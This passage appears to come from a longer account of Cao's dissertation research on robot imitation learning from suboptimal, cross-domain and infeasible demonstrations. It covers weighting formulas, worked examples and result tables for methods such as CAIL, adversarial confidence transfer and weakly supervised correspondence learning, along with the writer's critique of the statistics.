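They tested the method on a simulated driving task, three simulated bodies and a Panda robot arm, both simulated and real. In the hardest mixtures, only 1% of the 1,000 demonstrations were good ones from the learner's own body. The rest were split equally between poor demonstrations from the same body and good ones from a different body. The method beat GAIL, two methods designed for poor demonstrations, and SAIL, which was designed for different bodies. Using only one of the two scores gave worse results in these mixtures.

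Cao and Sadigh acknowledge that the learner may not have a simulator to practise in. The comparison with nearby demonstrations can also go wrong if, for example, a wall separates two neighbouring starting points, because their best returns may then be very different.

#### Training the learner to follow

The accuracy of the inverse dynamics model limits the replay, and the random movements used to train the model may never reach the states that matter. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the model and uses reinforcement learning to train the learner to follow the demonstrations with its own body. The reward falls as the learner strays from the recorded states.

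The learner starts only from the first state of each demonstration, which the method assumes it can reach, and has to get through the rest from there. They also considered placing the learner in each recorded state in turn and seeing how close it could get to the next one, but a different body may be unable to reach some of those states.

For a demonstration ξ with N steps, the weight is

w(ξ) = exp( ( −Σₜ γᵗ d(sₜ, sₜᵈ) − C ) / σ ),

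where t runs from 1 to N. Here sₜ is the learner's state at step t, sₜᵈ is the recorded state and d is the distance between them. The discount factor γ was 0.9 in all the experiments. C is normally the highest total reward that the learner achieved on any of the demonstrations, which gives the best one a weight of 1. A smaller σ makes the weights drop faster.

Suppose the three-joint arm follows two demonstrations of three steps each. It strays from the one that goes over the books by 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.073, or about 0.24. It strays from the one that goes around them by 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, for a discounted total of about 2.35. C is −0.24. With σ = 1, the weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2.11) = 0.12. With σ = 0.5, the second weight falls to about 0.015.

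The discount is meant to keep early deviations, which tend to grow, from making all infeasible demonstrations look equally bad. But it also makes the weight depend mostly on the beginning of the demonstration. By step 50, a deviation counts for about half a percent of its size, so a demonstration that becomes impossible to follow only late would lose little weight. Setting C this way also makes the weights relative, so the least bad demonstration gets a weight of 1 even if the learner can't follow any of them.

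The extra training is cheap. In the simulated tests it took about 500,000 steps, compared with 70 million for the imitation learning that followed.

#### How well it worked

Cao and colleagues ran six tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using four standard simulated bodies. They limited Swimmer's joints and changed the friction under Walker2d's feet, HalfCheetah's leg strength and the gravity acting on Hopper. In the first Walker2d setting, for example, the learner's feet had far more friction than normal. The learner had 100 demonstrations from bodies with fairly high friction and 1,000 from bodies with low friction.

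The table shows average expected returns over five training runs. The p-values, from Cao's dissertation, are for the comparison with the closest competitor. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Setting | Following | Replay | GAIL | SAIL | p-value |
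|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 74 | 48 | 31 | −3 | 0.116 |
| Walker2d, first | 3,144 | 227 | 261 | 19 | < 0.001 |
| Walker2d, second | 3,424 | – | – | – | 0.297 |
| HalfCheetah, first | 2,831 | 2,594 | 2,444 | −603 | 0.188 |
| HalfCheetah, second | 3,142 | – | – | – | 0.004 |
| Hopper | 3,330 | 1,916 | 3,010 | −7 | 0.026 |

The following method had the highest average in all six settings, but its lead was not statistically significant in three of them. With only five runs per method, a real but modest advantage could easily fail to reach significance. The first Walker2d result is by far the strongest. The learner did about as well as the demonstrators, who averaged 3,098, and still scored 3,138 with a fifth of the demonstrations.

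The replay method did worse than plain GAIL on Hopper and on the first Walker2d setting, which supports the argument that the inverse dynamics model was a weak point. SAIL did worst, probably because it follows the recorded states more strictly than GAIL does, including those the learner can't reach.

(The second HalfCheetah setting has an oddity. As printed, 500 of its 1,050 demonstrations come from a body identical to the learner's. Either this test was easier than the others or the dissertation and the paper list the demonstrators in the wrong order.)

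The team also tried the bookshelf task on a real Panda arm. They disabled four of the arm's seven joints to create the three-joint learner, which had five demonstrations from the three-joint version and 43 from the seven-joint one. In 100 trials, the learner succeeded more often and achieved a higher return with the team's method than with any of the others. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.000001).

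Its average return was 2,746, slightly above the demonstrators' 2,531, but its standard deviation was 2,712, compared with their 362. The penalty for hitting something was 10,000 points, so a few collisions probably explain most of that spread.

In all these tests, the different bodies were versions of the same robot or simulated creature. The method also assumes that the learner's and demonstrator's states are represented in the same way, which often wouldn't be true of two robots from different manufacturers.

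Cao's dissertation describes another limit. The method filters out demonstrations that are far from feasible but doesn't deal with feasible ones that fall short of the best the learner could do. It lacks the optimality score that the replay method used for this. The problem is most likely when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. A seven-joint arm could follow a three-joint arm's demonstrations exactly, so they would all get full weight, even if going around the books were quicker.

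## Learning from flawed demonstrations: the dissertation work

Imitation learning usually needs many demonstrations by someone who does the task as well as possible, on the same robot that has to learn it. Cao argues in his dissertation that such recordings are scarce, because human rationality is limited and robots with many joints are hard to control. Flawed recordings are much easier to get, but a robot that copies them all learns a flawed policy. Cao's answer is to work out what is wrong with each recording and decide how much to learn from it. He divides imperfect demonstrations into three kinds:

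- Suboptimal demonstrations come from the target robot, the one that has to learn, but show the task done badly, for example with a detour.
- Cross-domain demonstrations come from a different robot, but the target robot has equivalent states and actions.
- Infeasible demonstrations come from a different robot and show something that the target robot can't do.

Cao's feasibility papers deal with infeasible demonstrations. The three kinds of flawed demonstrations can overlap, since a recording from another robot may also be clumsy. The thesis has separate methods for each kind but none that sorts a mixed collection into all three, so users need to know roughly which kinds they have.

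### Scoring a demonstration by its return

Cao's first method for suboptimal demonstrations reuses the optimality score from his replay method as a measure of confidence. The score depends on how far a demonstration's return falls short of the best return from a nearby starting point.

Suppose one driver starts right beside a parking space and gets a return of 80, while another starts at the far end of the street and gets 58. The best return from nearby starting points is 95 for the first driver and 60 for the second. With σ = 10, the first driver gets a weight of exp(−1.125), or about 0.32, and the second gets exp(−0.02), or about 0.98. Return alone would favour the first driver, who fell further short of the best return from a similar start.

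Cao chose this formula over a linear scale because it nearly eliminates very bad demonstrations. A demonstration whose return is 30 points below the best nearby one gets a weight of only 0.01. But a demonstration with no neighbours is compared only with itself, so it gets a weight of 1 however bad it is.

The method gives every moment in a demonstration the same weight. Cao argues that this does little harm, because the important moments recur in many good demonstrations. Equal weighting still wastes the good first half of an attempt that fails at the end. The method also needs a return for every demonstration, which is hard to provide for tasks without a well-defined reward.

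### Learning the weights from a few rankings

Judging which of two recordings is better is often easier than judging by how much. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) uses such rankings to learn the weights. Songyuan Zhang of Tsinghua and Cao contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Yanan Sui and Sadigh and presented at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

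The method, CAIL, gives each pair of state and action its own weight, so the learner can use the good parts of a bad attempt. It has an inner loss, L_in, which measures how well the learner imitates the weighted demonstrations, and an outer loss, L_out, which measures whether the learner ranks a few demonstrations correctly. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a trial training step with the current weights w: θ′ = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, w).
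2. Adjust the weights so that the trial version ranks the demonstrations better: w ← w − α∇L_out(θ′).
3. Discard the trial step and take a real one from θ with the new weights.

θ stands for the network's parameters, and μ and α are the step sizes. The team used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for the imitation because it also produces a reward function, which they summed over each ranked demonstration. If the better of two demonstrations totals 3 and the worse one totals 5, the outer loss is 2. If the order is right, the loss is essentially zero. When too much weight on a clumsy demonstration raises the learned reward for clumsy behaviour, the ranking gets worse and the second step lowers that weight.

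Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises from one round to the next if the steps are small and the two losses pull the parameters in similar directions. The second condition assumes away much of the difficulty, since the losses could easily conflict. The proof covers only the ranking of the labelled demonstrations and doesn't guarantee a good policy.

#### Tests

The team tested CAIL on four tasks. Each had 200 demonstrations, of which the team ranked only ten. In Reacher, a simulated two-link arm has to reach a point, and in Ant, a simulated four-legged creature has to run. In the other two tasks, a simulated Panda arm and a real UR5e arm had to move a bottle past an obstacle and put it on a platform.

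The table shows average returns from Cao's dissertation. AIRL is the same imitation algorithm without weights, 2IWIL learns from confidence labels, and T-REX learns a reward from rankings. The last row is the best policy the team had for comparison.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −63 | −34 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −121 | −52 |
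| AIRL | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237 | −598 |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,934 | −2,004 |
| Best policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 |

CAIL performed best on all four tasks, but its lead over 2IWIL was not significant on Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.097). For Reacher and the real arm, the dissertation reports significant p-values against the "closest baseline", but the baselines it names, T-REX and AIRL, were not the closest in its table. CAIL's leads over 2IWIL on those two tasks are large compared with the spread between runs, so they are probably significant too. On the real arm, CAIL succeeded in all 100 trials, 2IWIL in 83 and AIRL in 33.

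The comparison with 2IWIL is somewhat unfair, because that method is designed for real confidence values. The team had only rankings, so they converted them into evenly spaced numbers. This is reasonable when only rankings are available, but the comparison doesn't show that CAIL would outperform 2IWIL if good confidence labels were available.

CAIL needed few rankings. On Reacher, it scored −8.0 with two demonstrations ranked, a single comparison, and −7.8 with all 200 ranked. T-REX improved from −84 to −27 over the same range. One comparison may have been enough partly because the Reacher demonstrations came from five policies of clearly different quality.

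The flawed demonstrations could also be useful on their own. When the team removed the optimal demonstrations from Ant, CAIL still did best, and this time its lead over 2IWIL was significant (p = 0.0067). AIRL first improved and then got worse as it converged toward the average quality of the demonstrations.

The team used partly trained policies for the Reacher and Ant demonstrations and handcrafted the arm demonstrations. None came from people struggling to control a robot, the problem that motivates the thesis. Cao lists two further limits: the collection must contain something useful to learn, and the demonstrator must have the same dynamics as the learner.

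### Borrowing confidence from another robot

CAIL still needs rankings of the target robot's own demonstrations. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (Cao, Wang and Sadigh, ICRA 2022) instead uses labels from a different robot. Cao and Zihan Wang contributed equally to the paper and decided the order of their names by coin flip.

Suppose a lab has confidence labels for demonstrations on a simulated arm and unlabelled demonstrations on a real one. This is close to the domain adaptation problem that Cao had worked on at Tsinghua, with confidence in place of the picture's class. Training has three stages:

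1. An encoder turns the simulated arm's states and actions into features, and a decoder learns to predict confidence from them.
2. The team freezes both networks and trains a second encoder for the real arm, until discriminators can't tell its features from the simulated arm's.
3. The second encoder and the old decoder together predict confidence for the real arm's demonstrations, which the learner then imitates with those weights.

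The second encoder is new compared with the Tsinghua methods, which used one feature extractor for both domains. Two robots may have different numbers of joints, so their states can't go into the same network.

The method is also new in using the order of events. Cao and colleagues give the example of two robots making burgers. If a discriminator compares only single steps, the alignment might match putting down the bottom bun with adding lettuce. They therefore use several discriminators, each comparing sequences of a different length. Another set compares sequences of predicted confidence, so that good moments are less likely to be matched with bad ones.

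#### Tests

In simulation, the team transferred confidence from a one-joint Reacher to a two-joint one, from a four-legged Ant to a five-legged one, and from a seven-joint Panda arm to a five-joint one. They compared their method with GAIL, which used no confidence, and with dynamics cycle-consistency (DCC), an existing method for translating between robots.

On Ant, their method scored 1,556, compared with 1,219 for DCC, 508 for GAIL and 1,623 with the true confidence values. The lead over DCC was significant on Ant (p = 0.031) but not on Reacher (p = 0.147).

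The arm had to reach the centre of a plate without hitting the edges. In the easier version, the recorded states included the position of the arm's tip, which means the same thing for both arms. The method succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for DCC. In the harder version, the states contained only joint measurements, and the bad demonstrations included collisions. The method's success rate fell to 52.4%, compared with 49.5% for DCC and 59.6% with the true confidence.

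The team reports p = 0.006 for the harder version, which seems too low given standard deviations of 8 and 15 points over ten runs. They may have treated single trials as independent, which would make the gap look more certain than it is.

They also transferred confidence from a simulated Panda arm to a real one that had to put a cube on a shelf. For each arm, people gave 35 demonstrations, 20 of which were collisions. The method beat DCC in both return (p = 0.0004) and success rate (p = 0.0052).

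A weakness may carry over from the Tsinghua work. Adversarial alignment matches whole distributions, so it should work best when both robots have a similar mix of good and bad demonstrations. In the simulated arm tests, the two mixes were identical. The team varied the source mix on Ant, and the return fell by only about 12% at worst, but they moved demonstrations only among the three weaker policies, while the two best always supplied 6 of the 200. They tested a much larger mismatch on Reacher, where the source ranged from mostly random to mostly optimal demonstrations while 94 of the 100 target demonstrations stayed random. The return stayed between −39.5 and −36.7, so the method tolerated the mismatch, at least on this simple task.

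Cao acknowledges that the method requires a correspondence between the two robots. He hoped to relax this requirement to a match between confidence values alone.

### Translating between robots with cheap labels

Another approach is to learn a correspondence between domains, which would let a robot use cross-domain demonstrations directly. Zihan Wang, Cao, Yilun Hao and Sadigh worked on this in *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, another ICRA 2022 paper, which became a chapter of the dissertation.

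Let Φ translate the first robot's states into the second robot's, and let H translate its actions. A correct translation satisfies

Φ(T₁(s, a)) = T₂(Φ(s), H(s, a)),

where T₁ and T₂ give the state that follows an action on each robot. In other words, acting and then translating should lead to the same state as translating and then acting.

DCC learns such a translation from unpaired recordings by enforcing this equation one step at a time, so small errors build up over a long movement. The translation can also be consistently wrong. If each robot has one recording of turning left and one of turning right, DCC may match one robot's left turn with the other's right turn and still satisfy the equation.

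People could prevent this by pairing equivalent states, but it is hard to say which joint angles of a four-legged ant match those of a five-legged one. Judging whether the two ants are in the same place is much easier. The team trains a network on such partial comparisons to score how similar two states are, and rewards translations that score well. They also enforce the equation over several steps instead of one.

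The table shows average returns when a policy trained for one body controls another through the translation. The last column gives the return of the optimal policy the team used as a reference.

| Test | DCC | DCC over five steps | Five steps and cheap labels | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 659 | 1,251 | 1,455 | 4,381 |
| Swimmer | 53 | 65 | 86 | 126 |
| Ant | 448 | 928 | 971 | 992 |
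| Simulated arm | −255 | −233 | −73 | −21 |

Both additions helped. On Ant, either one alone gave nearly the whole gain, since the labels with only one step scored 969. On the simulated arm, neither helped much without the other, and the labels with only one step scored −220. The return on HalfCheetah was only a third of the reference, so the translation was still poor.

The method did less well when the bodies were the same but the physics differed. With Hopper's gravity at 0.5 instead of 9.8, its best score was 326, reached by enforcing the equation over two steps. Using the old policy unchanged scored 270, and the reference scored 1,953. Enforcing the equation over three steps scored only 137, less than the unchanged policy. Cao suggests increasing the number of steps until performance stops improving, but this requires testing the policy on the new robot.

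He also acknowledged that the labels still required domain knowledge or expert help. He wanted future methods to need fewer labels and to work out automatically which facts are worth comparing.

### The last robotics papers

Cao ends the dissertation by calling it "only a step" towards learning from imperfect demonstrations. He considers the problem important for making imitation learning widely usable, and perhaps for building robots with human-level intelligence. He thinks solving it will require machine learning and robotics researchers to work together.

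One item of future work concerns robots with several kinds of sensor, since each of his methods assumed a single kind of input. Cao was already working on this as third author of *Masked Imitation Learning* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on which sensors a robot should ignore. It later appeared at the robotics conference IROS in 2023.

Extra sensors can make a policy worse because it may learn to rely on irrelevant information. A robot that has only seen people cut apples with green-handled knives may fail when the handle is red. Colours also often differ between a simulator and the real world, while depth measurements may change less.

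The method starts with every sensor switched on. For each sensor in turn, it trains one policy with the sensor and one without it, then keeps whichever setting does better on a small set of demonstrations from a different environment. As in CAIL, an inner loop trains a policy by imitation and an outer loop evaluates it on separate data.

Small errors at each step can add up, so Hao and colleagues also train a model of how the environment responds to actions, and use it to compare whole predicted movements with the recorded ones. They report that choosing sensors improved performance by up to 5.6 times in one setting. The search takes a lot of computation because it retrains policies for each sensor. It could also miss two sensors that are useful only together, since it switches one sensor on or off at a time.

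Cao's other late paper, *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, was again about infeasible demonstrations, this time with Long as a coauthor. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022), who presented it at the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning, point out a problem with Cao's earlier method of training the learner to follow every demonstration. Different robots may act differently in the same state, and a single policy can't follow them all. The policy may then follow even feasible demonstrations badly, and the method may give them too little weight.

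To solve this, the team first groups similar demonstrations. A network learns to give excerpts from the same recording similar features and excerpts from different recordings different ones, while a second loss term pulls the features towards a limited number of cluster centres. The team then runs GAIL separately in each group and uses the trained discriminator's output as the weight. This output is near 1 for the learner's own behaviour, so recorded movements that resemble it get a higher weight, because the learner can probably reproduce them.

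The team reports that the new method earned the best returns in three MuJoCo settings, a driving task and a box-pushing task with a simulated arm. On Hopper, with equal numbers of demonstrations from four levels of gravity, it scored 3,259, compared with 2,947 for the following method and 2,926 for plain GAIL, which uses no weights. With five times as many demonstrations from the two least similar levels, the scores were 3,104, 2,361 and 2,761. The following method fell below plain GAIL at that ratio but was ahead again when the ratio rose to ten.

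The new method trains a separate GAIL model for each group, so it might be impractical with hundreds of groups. The learner also has to explore, which could be unsafe on a real robot. Finally, Qiu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations would be optimal for the learner, and leave to future work the combination of different bodies, different habits and poor performance.
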